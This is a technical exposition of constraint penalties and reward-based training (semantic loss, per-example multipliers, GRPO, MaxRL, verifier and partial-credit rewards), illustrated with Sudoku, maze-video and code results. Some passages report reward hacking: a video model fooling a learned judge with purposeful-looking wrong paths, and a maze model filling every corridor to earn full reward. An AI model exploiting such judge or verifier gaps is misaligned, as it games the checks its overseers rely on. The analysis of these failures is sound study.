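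where $U$ runs over the 27 rows, columns and boxes. A valid board has a penalty of zero. A cross-entropy term for the clues completes the loss. The training never compares the blanks with a reference solution, so it doesn't penalise a valid board for differing from one.

But boards that are far from valid can also have a penalty of zero. If every digit has probability 1/9 in every cell, each sum is 9 × 1/9 = 1. The clues rule out this board, but not the average of two solutions. In the earlier puzzle with six blanks and two solutions, a network can give each of the two possible digits in every blank a probability of 1/2. All the sums are again 1, but sampling the cells separately gives a valid board only 2 times in 64.

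| Prediction | Count penalty | Semantic loss (nats) | Validity rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One valid board, with certainty | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Every digit at 1/9 in every cell | 0 | 127.7 | about 3 in 10⁵⁶ |
| Average of the two solutions | 0 | 3.5 | 3% |
| A valid board with one wrong cell, with certainty | 0.22 | infinite | 0% |

Like the squared error on pixels, this penalty accepts averages of valid outputs.

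Spitznagel and Keuper's networks usually output definite digits, although the penalty does not require it. In 1,000 runs on a puzzle with at least a million solutions, their best type of network produced 997 valid boards. On puzzles with 55 or more blanks, it solved 87.8% and filled 99.2% of the blanks consistently with a valid solution. The failed boards therefore had about four or five wrong cells on average, so most were probably close to valid.

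In one task, half of an image's pixels must be black and half white. Pixel values $x_i$ run from −1 for black to 1 for white, so an all-grey image has the right average. To push each pixel towards black or white, the training loss includes an extra term, the average of $1-x_i^2$, which is zero only if every pixel is fully black or white. The best network met the ratio exactly in 96.8% of images. A network whose cells see only their immediate neighbours did so in only 26.0% with the same loss, so the loss alone does not ensure the right ratio.

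The penalty can also conflict with other goals. When Spitznagel and Keuper trained a network directly on pictures of Sudoku boards, it drew either clear digits that broke the rules or misshapen digits that satisfied them. They solved this by training separate networks to read and draw the digits.

### Letting training set the weight

With a fixed weight, one has to guess which value will produce the desired validity rate. A multiplier is a weight that training adjusts to keep the violation $V$ within a stated limit, $V \le \varepsilon$. It rises while $V$ is above $\varepsilon$ and falls towards zero while $V$ is below it. In the two-cell example, a limit of 0.105 nats requires 90% validity, so the multiplier should settle at 9.

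One multiplier for the whole data set controls only the average violation. If the average semantic loss must stay below 0.05 nats, one input in a hundred can still have a loss of almost 5 nats, which means that only about 0.7% of the outputs for that input are valid. Applying the same limit to every input would guarantee that at least 95% of the outputs for each input are valid.

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, give each training example its own multiplier $\lambda_i$. For $N$ examples with ordinary losses $\ell_i$ and violations $V_i$, they minimise

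$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ell_i + \alpha\Big(V_i-\varepsilon+\frac{\lambda_i}{2\alpha}\Big)_+^2 - \frac{\lambda_i^2}{4\alpha}\right]$$

over the model's parameters, where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values with zero and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The weight on example $i$ is then effectively $\lambda_i + 2\alpha(V_i-\varepsilon)$, or zero if this is negative. The squared term, which makes this an augmented Lagrangian, helps because the losses of neural networks are not convex. With a purely linear penalty, there may be no multiplier at which the best model just meets the limit.

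Some limits may be impossible to meet, for instance because an example is mislabeled. A relaxed version therefore lets training raise the limit for individual examples, with a penalty that grows with the square of the increase.

In one test, a model had to score the right passage for a search query above nine wrong ones by a set margin while favouring short passages. The tail violation in the table is the average violation over the worst 5% of test examples. The ranking score is the average of one divided by the right passage's rank.

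| Method | Tail violation | Length objective (lower is better) | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight 0.1 | 224 | 2.4 | 0.39 |
| Fixed weight 1 | 112 | 43.6 | 0.59 |
| Fixed weight 10 | 21 | 81.5 | 0.62 |
| One multiplier, average margin of 50 | 112 | 1.7 | 0.51 |
| One multiplier, average margin of 100 | 145 | 40.3 | 0.64 |
| One multiplier per example, margin of 3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.74 |

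Larger fixed weights seem to reduce large violations, although Hounie and colleagues conclude that they do not. In their table, raising the weight a hundredfold cut the tail violation by about nine tenths but made the length objective 35 times worse. Requiring a larger average margin did not shrink the tail, because large margins on easy queries offset failures on hard ones.

The advantage was smaller when the constraint was to refuse harmful requests. A model with one multiplier per example refused 99.8% of them, and on harmless requests a judge preferred its answers to the original model's in 45.0% of cases. For a model with a strict average limit, the figures were 100% and 41.2%.

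These multipliers act only on training examples, so their effect may not carry over to new inputs. On another safety data set, the method changed the distribution of violations in training but barely changed it on test data. In an experiment with pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the method ranked 5% more training pairs correctly than a standard method, but the same number of test pairs. Meeting every limit in training therefore does not guarantee a higher validity rate in use.

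### Following every rule with the wrong symbols

A penalty can also succeed on the training data for the wrong reason. Gao and Jiang (2026), in *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning*, trained networks on 4×4 Sudoku boards where each cell contains a photograph of an aeroplane, car, bird or cat instead of a digit. The network has to name the class in each cell, and each class must appear once in every row, column and box.

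In abductive learning, a program finds all the labellings that satisfy the rules and weights them by the network's current probabilities. Their weighted average becomes the next training target. Gao and Jiang show that, with exact calculation, training on this target follows the gradient of the semantic loss, up to a constant factor. They trained the network using only the rules and, on some boards, the true class of the top left cell.

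| Boards with one revealed cell | Runs that learned the classes | Cells named correctly in the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 of 8 | – |
| 20% | 2 of 8 | 5–54% |
| 2% | 1 of 8 | 0.4–50% |

All the runs that failed to learn the classes still satisfied every rule and matched every revealed cell on all training boards. The rules allow this because a valid board stays valid if a network labels every bird a cat and every cat a bird. The revealed cells covered all four classes and should have prevented such a swap, but the networks labeled those cells correctly and used a different labeling on nearly all cells of the other boards.

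A Sudoku verifier would accept these outputs because it compares the predicted labels with each other, not with the photographs. Researchers call such solutions reasoning shortcuts. When every training example has a complete reference output, the ordinary loss ties the symbols to their meaning. Shortcuts are a greater risk when the penalty has to replace most of the training labels.

Constraints that prevent a complete swap can still leave errors. In another test, Gao and Jiang grouped 1,024 pictures of birds and cats into sets of four and gave the models only the number of cats in each set. In 60 of 64 training runs, the model matched every count, but these models mislabelled an average of 8–11% of the training images, depending on the optimiser. On new sets, they gave the right count 58–64% of the time, compared with 82% for models trained on the true labels.

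More training with the same penalty may not correct the errors. Suppose any two valid labellings differ in at least two places, as in the two-cell example. To change one label, the network has to pass through a point where both options are equally likely. Whatever the other labels are, at most one option completes a valid labelling, so the probability of satisfying all the rules at that point is at most one half. Gao and Jiang prove that once this probability exceeds one half, further training cannot change any label. The proof assumes fixed image features, exact calculation and small enough steps.

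The relative weights of different constraints also matter. In a third test, the network learned from the number of cats in pairs of images. Pairs with no cats or two cats determine both labels, but pairs with one cat don't determine which image has the cat. Together, the counts allowed only the correct labels. With 90% of the weight on the one-cat pairs, all 96 runs found these labels. With 98%, 25 runs reversed every label, which gave the wrong count for every pair with no cats or two cats. Gao and Jiang corrected all 25 by temporarily lowering the weight to 80%.

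A few labels can be enough if they are spread over all the examples. When Gao and Jiang gave the true label for one cell on every Sudoku board, the networks classified 93.8% of new photographs correctly, compared with 93.9% when every cell was labeled.

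## Training on a terminal reward from a verifier

A constraint penalty needs a measure of violation that changes smoothly with the model's probabilities, but reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not. The model generates complete outputs, a verifier gives each one a terminal reward, and training makes the rewarded outputs more probable. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 for a valid output and 0 for any other, so a Sudoku board with one wrong cell gets the same reward as a board of random digits. Supervised training never scores either board, because it evaluates the model only on examples from the data.

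### The policy gradient

For a given input, let $r(y)$ be the reward for output $y$ and $q(y)$ the model's probability of generating it. The expected reward is $J = \sum_y q(y)\,r(y)$. The verifier does not depend on the model's parameters, so only $q$ has a gradient, and $\nabla q = q\,\nabla\log q$. Therefore

$$\nabla J = \sum_y r(y)\,\nabla q(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\,r(y)\,\nabla \log q(y)\,\big].$$

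This is the policy gradient, where "policy" means a model that chooses actions. The right side is an average over the model's own samples, so one can estimate it by drawing $N$ outputs, running the verifier on each and averaging the results. The factor $\nabla\log q(y)$ is the gradient supervised training would compute if $y$ were a training example. With rewards of 0 and 1, the update therefore amounts to supervised training on the model's own valid outputs.

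Most methods also subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from every reward. This usually makes the gradient estimate less noisy, and it leaves the expected gradient unchanged because $\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log q(y)] = \nabla\sum_y q(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$. Invalid outputs then have negative weight, so training makes them less probable.

The reward does not show where an output went wrong. If a Sudoku board has one wrong cell, the update lowers the probability of all 81 digits, including the 80 correct ones. The correct digits regain probability only because they also appear in valid samples, while the wrong digit does not.

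### Expected reward and semantic loss

With rewards of 0 and 1, the expected reward is the validity rate $Z$, and the semantic loss is $-\log Z$. Maximising the reward and minimising the semantic loss therefore have closely related gradients:

$$\nabla \log Z = \frac{1}{Z}\,\nabla Z.$$

*From Language to Programs* (2017) describes the same relation for models that write programs, where many different programs can produce the right result.

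For a single input, both gradients point in the same direction, but they weight inputs differently. Raising one puzzle's validity rate from 1% to 2% adds 0.01 to the expected reward, as does raising another's from 50% to 51%. The first change lowers the semantic loss by 0.69 nats and the second by only 0.02.

Instead of summing over all valid outputs, Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, optimise the same logarithm by sampling. Their method, MaxRL, rests on the identity

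$$\nabla \log Z = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log q(y) \mid y \in C\big],$$

which means that one can average over the valid samples alone. In practice, the program divides the sum by the number of valid samples instead of by $N$. This needs neither a logical circuit nor the assumption that the variables are independent.

The estimate is not exact for a finite number of samples. The logarithm can be written as a series,

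$$\log Z = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-Z)^k}{k},$$

where $(1-Z)^k$ is the probability that $k$ draws all fail. Tajwar and colleagues prove that $N$ samples give an unbiased gradient for the first $N$ terms. One sample per input gives ordinary expected reward, and more samples bring the objective closer to the semantic loss. At a validity rate of 2%, the semantic loss multiplies $\nabla Z$ by 50, whereas MaxRL with eight samples multiplies it by about 7.5.

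In tests with a 3-million-parameter transformer on 17×17 mazes, which can have several valid paths, MaxRL with 4 samples per maze did better than a standard expected-reward method with 128. MaxRL with 16 samples also did better than GRPO with 128.

### A GRPO group of eight

GRPO compares samples drawn for the same input. If a group has rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the weight or *advantage* of sample $i$ is

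$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose two of eight Sudoku boards are valid. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each valid board gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each invalid board gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58, whether it has one wrong cell or fifty.

MaxRL, in the version that its inventors use in practice, divides by the mean instead of the standard deviation. This table compares the two.

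| Valid samples out of 8 | GRPO: valid | GRPO: invalid | MaxRL: valid | MaxRL: invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +7.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +3.00 | −1.00 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.14 | −1.00 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

GRPO and MaxRL both give a rare success more weight than plain expected reward does, and MaxRL gives it much more than GRPO. Averaged over many large groups, GRPO multiplies $\nabla Z$ by $1/\sqrt{Z(1-Z)}$, which is about 7 when the validity rate $Z$ is either 2% or 98%. GRPO therefore puts as much weight on puzzles that the model almost always solves as on those it almost never solves.

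Two further parts of GRPO keep the updates small. Every token of a sample shares the sample's advantage $A$, and the objective for each token is

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the sample was drawn. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token in a valid sample gets no further push from that sample once it has become 20% more probable. The second part, as Wang, Gao and Ke (2025), in *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards*, write it, is a penalty on the KL divergence from a reference model, usually the one that training started from.

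### The optimum under a KL penalty

For plain expected reward, one can calculate where this penalty leads. Let $q_0$ be the reference model and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. The objective is

$$\sum_y q(y)\left[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{q(y)}{q_0(y)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*) + \text{constant},\qquad q^*(y) \propto q_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so the best model is $q^*$. With a binary reward, it multiplies the weight of every valid output by $e^{1/\beta}$ and leaves the invalid ones alone. The odds of validity therefore rise by that factor:

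$$\frac{Z^*}{1-Z^*} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{Z_0}{1-Z_0}.$$

If 30% of the reference model's outputs are valid, the odds of a valid output are 0.43. At $\beta = 0.5$, the odds rise by a factor of $e^2 = 7.4$ to 3.17, so 76% of outputs are valid.

| $\beta$ | Validity rate, starting from 30% | Starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 98.5% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 96% |

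The probability of every valid output is multiplied by the same factor, so their proportions stay as they were in $q_0$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum approaches the filtered distribution given by rejection sampling from the reference model. This removes the part of the excess loss that comes from invalid outputs, but not the part that comes from dividing probability badly among valid ones. Without any KL penalty, the reward is equally high for every distribution over $C$, including one that always produces the same board.

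GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes the formula. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyses repeated GRPO updates with a KL penalty and proves that they converge to a higher validity rate than the reference model's.

### Groups without a valid sample

These formulas assume exact gradients. In practice, the model has to generate a valid output before training can reinforce it. If all eight samples receive zero reward, the mean reward and every advantage are also zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the hardest problems, from which the model could learn the most, are the most likely to produce these all-zero groups.

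At a validity rate of 2%, the chance that a group of eight has no valid sample is $0.98^8$, or 85%. At 0.1%, it is 99.2%. Larger groups reduce this chance but require more computation, and even with 64 samples, 27% of groups have no valid sample at a validity rate of 2%. Groups in which every sample is valid also provide no training signal, so most of the computation is wasted as a model approaches 100% validity.

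For this reason, training normally begins with a supervised stage that raises the validity rate enough for the model to earn some rewards. Wang and colleagues add a stage between supervised training and RLVR, in which the model earns rewards for restoring hidden formulas or putting shuffled solution steps back in order. On mathematics benchmarks, this raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt by about 10% relative to ordinary RLVR.

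Researchers first combined a supervised start with a reward for whole outputs in 2015 and 2016, for machine translation. Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues trained a network with cross-entropy, then let it write a growing part of each sentence by itself and rewarded overlap with a reference translation. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) note in *Matching Features, Not Tokens* that this method still relied on token-level supervision. Shiqi Shen and colleagues minimised the expected error over a set of translations sampled from the model. Mohammad Norouzi and colleagues instead trained the model by maximum likelihood on altered versions of each reference, which they drew without sampling from the model, with probabilities proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ measures similarity to the reference and $\tau$ is a constant. All three methods used graded scores, so a near miss scored almost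 as high as a correct output.

### Making a video model's steps random

*Wan-R1* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies GRPO to a flow model that generates video. The model receives a picture of a maze and has to show a marker, such as a coloured ball, moving from the start to the goal. GRPO starts from a version of the open model Wan2.2-TI2V-5B already trained on videos of solved mazes.

An ordinary flow sampler is random only in its starting noise. After that, each step follows from the one before, so there is no probability for the policy gradient to raise or lower. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) solves this by adding noise at every step. If time $t$ runs from noise at 0 to the finished video at 1, one step of length $\Delta$ becomes

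$$x_{t+\Delta} = x_t + \Big(v_\theta(x_t,t) + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\,s(x_t,t)\Big)\Delta + \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta}\;\epsilon.$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the network's predicted direction, $\sigma_t$ sets the amount of new noise, $\epsilon$ is a standard normal draw and $s$ is the score, which can be calculated from $v_\theta$. Noise alone would spread the samples too far. The score term exactly cancels the extra spread by pulling them back towards probable states, so with small steps the distribution at each time $t$ stays the same as before. Each step is now a draw from a normal distribution whose centre depends on the network, so GRPO can calculate the probability of every step and apply the video's advantage to all of them.

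Liu and colleagues draw eight videos per maze, using 30 steps each during training and 50 in tests. A tracking program follows the ball, and the reward has three parts:

- Exact match, with a weight of 0.3, is 1 if every step follows the stored optimal path and 0 otherwise.
- Precision, with a weight of 0.5, is the share of the path that the ball completes before its first mistake.
- Fidelity, with a weight of 0.2, is the share of background pixels that stay the same throughout the video.

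This terminal reward gives partial credit. If a ball follows the first seven steps of a ten-step path and then goes wrong, but the maze stays intact, the reward is 0.5 × 0.7 for the path plus 0.2 for the maze, or 0.55.

### Results on five kinds of maze

The table compares the supervised model with the model after GRPO. Trapfields contain areas that the marker must avoid, and Sokoban is a game about pushing boxes. The original model, which had no supervised training on mazes, scored 0% exact match on every task.

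| Task | Exact match before | Exact match after | Goal reached before | Goal reached after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular maze | 33.3% | 61.1% | 76.4% | 75.0% |
| Irregular maze | 56.9% | 47.9% | 69.4% | 69.7% |
| Trapfield | 38.9% | 90.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 3D maze | 65.3% | 94.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Sokoban | 4.2% | 30.6% | 69.4% | 68.1% |

Exact match rose sharply on four tasks but fell by nine points on irregular mazes, which have curved paths. Liu and colleagues nevertheless write that the new model "consistently outperforms" the supervised one. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of 1/72, which suggests about 72 test mazes per task, so the fall could be due to chance. But it is probably real, because exact match on irregular mazes also fell at every level of difficulty when both models were trained only on easy mazes, including from 54.2% to 20.8% on hard ones. In the same comparison,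 exact match on regular mazes rose at every level, including from 0% to 29.2% on hard ones.

After GRPO, the model clearly took the optimal path more often, but the share of videos in which the marker reaches the goal hardly changed on any task. Exact match counts only the optimal path, so it excludes longer routes that break no rule. Reaching the goal does not prove that the marker stayed within the walls. The share of legal solutions must therefore lie between the two measures. On regular mazes, it was between 33% and 76% before GRPO and between 61% and 75% afterwards, so it may have risen a great deal or not at all.

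The supervised start was essential. When Liu and colleagues applied GRPO directly to the original model, exact match on regular mazes was 0% and the ball reached the goal in 2.8% of the videos. With the supervised start, a reward for exact match alone raised exact match to 58.3%, which is 25 percentage points above the supervised model and nearly as high as with the combined reward. They nevertheless describe the improvement from such sparse rewards as limited.

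### When a learned judge gives the reward

Writing a verifier for video takes work, so Liu and colleagues tried using another neural network as the judge. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that takes in images and text, whether each video solved the maze and used its answer as the reward.

Exact match fell to 11.1%, from 33.3% for the supervised model that training started from. The video model had learned to show a ball moving smoothly and with apparent purpose along a wrong path, and the judge gave these videos high scores. In one case, the judge gave full marks to a video with visible glitches and reported no glitches. GRPO raises whatever the reward measures, so it also trains the model to exploit any systematic error in the judge.

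A program can have such gaps too. If a verifier checks only the ball's path, a model can earn the reward by making a wall disappear in a later frame. The fidelity term is meant to prevent this, but its weight is only 0.2. In Sokoban, fidelity fell from 94.1% to 73.0% while exact match rose, so some videos may solve a different puzzle from the one in the picture.

### New ability or better use of existing ability

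A model can only learn from rewards it earns, which raises the question of whether RLVR teaches it anything new. Researchers usually test this with pass@$k$, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ samples is correct. If training only makes the model produce solutions it could already find more often, pass@1 should rise while pass@$k$ for large $k$ stays the same or falls.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with RLVR did better at $k = 1$, but their base models overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about nine percentage points at $k = 128$. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result, because for 24 of 25 school problems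 that a base model rarely solved, at least one of its correct answers had sound reasoning.

Later results fit this account in part. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a single small run on a 14-billion-parameter model, in which pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell below the base model's. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) let a base model write solutions to 120 competition problems and replaced a token only where the trained model's first choice differed. Training had raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%, and replacing these tokens, about 4% of the total, recovered 90.5% of that gain. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35%. Making the base model's likely solutions even more likely, without the trained model's choices, recovered nothing on these problems. Training had therefore changed a few decisions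 and not simply sharpened the whole distribution.

The formula for the KL-regularised optimum helps explain why the two sides can disagree about the same training. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy solves it 69% of the time. Every solution it produces already had nonzero probability under the base model, yet sampling the base model 1,024 times would find one only about 10% of the time. In practice, the model would almost never earn a reward on this problem in a group of eight samples, so it would have to learn the method from easier problems and apply it to this one.

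Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe observed this kind of transfer in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). They trained a transformer from scratch to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time, then used GRPO to teach it to reduce a long string to a single target letter. The harder problems fit within the 256-token limit only if the model combines several rules into one step, which it had never seen in its training data. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each, while the trained model could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

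The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so the model could also have earned it with illegal steps. Because the rules are known, Abdulsalam and colleagues could check every step. Most of the shortcuts that the model came to rely on were legal. Supervised training on the model's own successful outputs produced many more illegal shortcuts. This training copies every step of a successful output, including wrong steps that didn't prevent success, while GRPO also lowers the probability of steps that are more common in failures than in successes.

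A second version of the test had Qwen3-4B, a general language model, simplify logical circuits. The model first learned to remove one gate at a time. It was then tested on four difficulty levels with 40 problems each. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them within 16 attempts, although the starting model had rarely solved any in 1,024 attempts. In the letter task, new combinations never appeared reliably unless the original training data contained chains of several reductions.

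Other evidence for new ability is weaker. *KARL* (2026) reports that a model trained on tasks with many steps did better in two attempts than its base model did in sixteen, but base models in Yue and colleagues' tests often needed more than sixteen attempts to catch up. Cai and colleagues found that ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points across five models, while their own method raised it by 9.8. That method shows the model about 20 solutions from a stronger teacher before each of three rounds of GRPO, so some of the new ability may come from the teacher.

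Part of the drop in pass@$k$ at large $k$ may also come from GRPO's weighting. When Tajwar and colleagues trained two models on mathematics problems, GRPO lowered pass@$k$ for large $k$, whereas MaxRL raised it above the base model's in seven of eight tests. This difference in coverage matters mainly if a verifier will later filter many samples.

### Matching features without a verifier

Many kinds of text have no verifier. Jelassi and colleagues propose Energy-Based Fine-Tuning, which also trains on the model's own samples but compares them with real text. A frozen copy of the starting model turns each text into a list of numbers, its features $\phi$. The loss is the squared distance between the average features of generated and real continuations:

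$$\Big\lVert\, \mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim q}[\phi(\hat y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[\phi(y)] \,\Big\rVert^2 .$$

To reduce it with a policy gradient, they draw $n$ continuations and give continuation $j$ the reward

$$r_j = 2\,\phi(\hat y_j)\cdot\phi(y) - \frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{i\ne j}\phi(\hat y_j)\cdot\phi(\hat y_i).$$

The first term favours continuations that resemble the real one. The second term penalises continuations that resemble each other, which keeps the model from always producing the same text.

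They used a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes code to compare this method with supervised training and with RLVR, which rewarded programs that passed all unit tests. The table gives the best result for each method.

| Training | Greedy accuracy | Pass@16 | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 48.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 |
| Supervised | 48.3% | 72.8% | 0.289 |
| Reward from unit tests | 53.5% | 75.2% | 0.774 |
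| Energy-Based Fine-Tuning | 54.8% | 77.1% | 0.207 |

The reward from unit tests improved the programs but more than doubled the likelihood loss, so choosing between these models by validation loss would have meant rejecting one of the better ones. *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, a summary by Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) of their own work, says such a reward shows the model "whether the code was correct, not how". Feature matching improved both measures, and it reached a lower likelihood loss than supervised training even when its objective contained no likelihood term.

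However, the method does not enforce hard constraints. In the earlier two-cell example, the valid answers are 1, 2 and 2, 1. Suppose the features record only which digit is in each cell. A model that writes 1, 1 half the time and 2, 2 the other half then matches the average features of the data, although it never produces a valid answer. Features that also record pairs of digits would distinguish this model's outputs from the data. Jelassi and colleagues prove that if the features are rich enough, only the true distribution has the lowest loss, and they expect a large network's features to be nearly rich enough.

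A second limit is that the model generates only eight tokens at a time during training, so the reward never depends on a finished program. A missing declaration or an unclosed bracket hundreds of tokens earlier affects the reward only if the features reflect the mistake. A verifier, where one exists, can check the finished program for such mistakes, and Jelassi and colleagues present feature matching as a complement to verifier rewards.

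## Choosing between all-or-nothing and partial-credit rewards

Even with a perfect verifier, someone has to decide how much reward to give an invalid output. An all-or-nothing reward gives it zero, so a model that rarely produces valid outputs has little to learn from. A partial-credit reward gives points for each rule an output satisfies, which helps early in training. But a near miss then scores almost as high as a valid output, so training can settle on near misses, as it can with a likelihood or pixel loss.

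### Averages and products of the same scores

Suppose a verifier gives each path through a maze two scores between 0 and 1. The connection score is the fraction of the way to the goal that the path covers, and the wall score is the fraction of its cells that are not walls.

| Path | Connection | Walls | Average | Product | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reaches the goal, 1 of 20 cells in a wall | 1 | 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.95 | 0 |
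| Reaches the goal, 10 of 20 cells in walls | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Never leaves the start | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The average gives half the maximum reward to a path that never leaves the start, because a good score on one rule makes up for a bad score on another. *RVPO* (2026) warns of the same problem in language models, where a large score for helpfulness can outweigh the penalty for a broken JSON format. The product gives no reward to the path that stays at the start, but both the average and the product give the near miss in the second row at least 95% of the full reward.

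At the optimum under a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$, the product raises the ratio of the valid path's probability to the near miss's by a factor of only $e^{0.05/0.1} = 1.65$. If near misses start out 20 times as common as valid paths, they are still 12 times as common at the optimum. An all-or-nothing reward raises the ratio by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

GRPO's normalisation removes much of the difference between averaging the rule scores and multiplying them. Every path in the table has a perfect score on at least one rule, so its average is 0.5 plus half its product, and GRPO calculates the same advantages from both. In a group with one valid path, one path with a single cell in a wall and six that never leave the start, the valid path gets an advantage of +1.79 and the path that enters the wall gets +1.67. An all-or-nothing reward gives them +2.65 and −0.38.

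Giving partial credit a small weight may not help either. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that when a group contains only two reward levels, GRPO's advantages do not depend on the gap between them. If two of eight samples earn partial credit and the rest earn nothing, each of the two gets an advantage of +1.73, whether the credit is 0.5 or 0.01, which is the same advantage two fully valid samples would get if the rest earned nothing.

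Products differ more from averages when there are many rules or when one score is binary. An output that scores 1 on two rules and 0 on a third has an average score of 0.67 but a product of zero. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) shows that multiplying by a binary score is the same as gating, where secondary scores count only for outputs that pass the main test. For molecules that must meet several requirements, *C-MORAL* (2026) uses the geometric mean, which responds most to the lowest score. With scores of 0.9 and 0.1, a small increase in the lower score raises the reward nine times as much as the same increase in the higher score.

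### Video puzzles that the model almost never solves

The best evidence for partial credit comes from VideoRLVR, the method that Zhu and colleagues use to train a video model with GRPO. The model, which is also the basis of Wan-R1, receives a picture of a puzzle and has to generate a video of the solution. In addition to mazes and Sokoban, Zhu and colleagues use FlowFree, where the player connects pairs of coloured dots with paths that may not cross and must fill the grid. A program reads the video and calculates one of three rewards:

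- For mazes, it multiplies a connection score by a wall score.
- For FlowFree, it adds four scores: valid paths between dots (weight 0.15), preserved dots (0.35), connected regions of colour (0.30) and the share of the grid filled (0.20).
- For Sokoban, it averages the share of boxes on their targets and the share of legal moves.

Some useless outputs earn credit under the summed rewards. A FlowFree video that changes nothing should earn at least 0.35 because it preserves all the dots. A 20-move Sokoban solution with one illegal move earns 0.975.

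The table shows results on 1,000 new puzzles of each kind. Success means the video satisfies every rule in the check. The F1 score measures how well the coloured cells agree with a reference solution. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Training | Maze success | Sokoban success | FlowFree success | FlowFree F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 supervised epochs | 66.1% | 2.9% | 2.4% | 42.4 |
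| 10 supervised epochs | 69.0% | 2.7% | 2.5% | 42.8 |
| 5 supervised epochs, then GRPO | 72.2% | 6.1% | 7.9% | 44.0 |

On FlowFree, five more supervised epochs made almost no difference, while GRPO more than tripled the success rate, though the F1 score barely changed. But GRPO also used far more computation. It generates 16 videos for each puzzle and trains on ten denoising steps of each, whereas five supervised epochs use each training video only five times.

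To test whether partial credit mattered, Zhu and colleagues replaced it with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. After 1,000 training steps, success on mazes rose from 66.1% to 72.9%, slightly more than with the product, but the difference is within sampling error. On FlowFree, success stayed between 2.3% and 2.6% throughout. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the low starting rate, and say the same of Sokoban without giving figures.

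At a starting success rate of 2.4%, 32% of groups of 16 would contain at least one success if every puzzle had the same success rate. The successes were probably concentrated on a few easy puzzles, which would leave even more groups with none.

An all-or-nothing reward can also be exploited if its checks are incomplete. When Zhu and colleagues removed the KL penalty, the model learned to fill every corridor of the maze, which earned the maximum reward because it connected the start to the goal without touching a wall. An all-or-nothing reward based on the same two checks would have accepted this too, because neither check requires a single path. With the penalty, the final model does not seem to have relied on this exploit. The share of its drawn pixels on the reference path rose from 80.2% to 82.1%, whereas filling the corridors would have lowered it.

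### Programs that pass most of their tests

Partial credit has been less useful for training models to write programs. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares rewarding programs for the share of unit tests they pass with rewarding only programs that pass them all. The researchers tested both rewards on three models, using GRPO for all three and also RLOO, a related method, for one.

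With the pass-rate reward, the share of problems solved in one attempt changed by −2.2 to +0.3 percentage points, and the share solved in at least one of 16 attempts fell by 1.7 to 2.3 points. Each difference is small for a test of 403 problems, but the 16-attempt share fell in all four comparisons.

In one problem, a program must compute, for each number in a grid, the product of all the other numbers modulo 12,345. One program multiplied everything together and then divided by each number, and it passed 84% of the tests before the huge integers made it time out. Another program passed fewer tests because of a logical error but was closer to a correct solution. The first program got the higher pass-rate reward, even though fixing it would have required a different algorithm.

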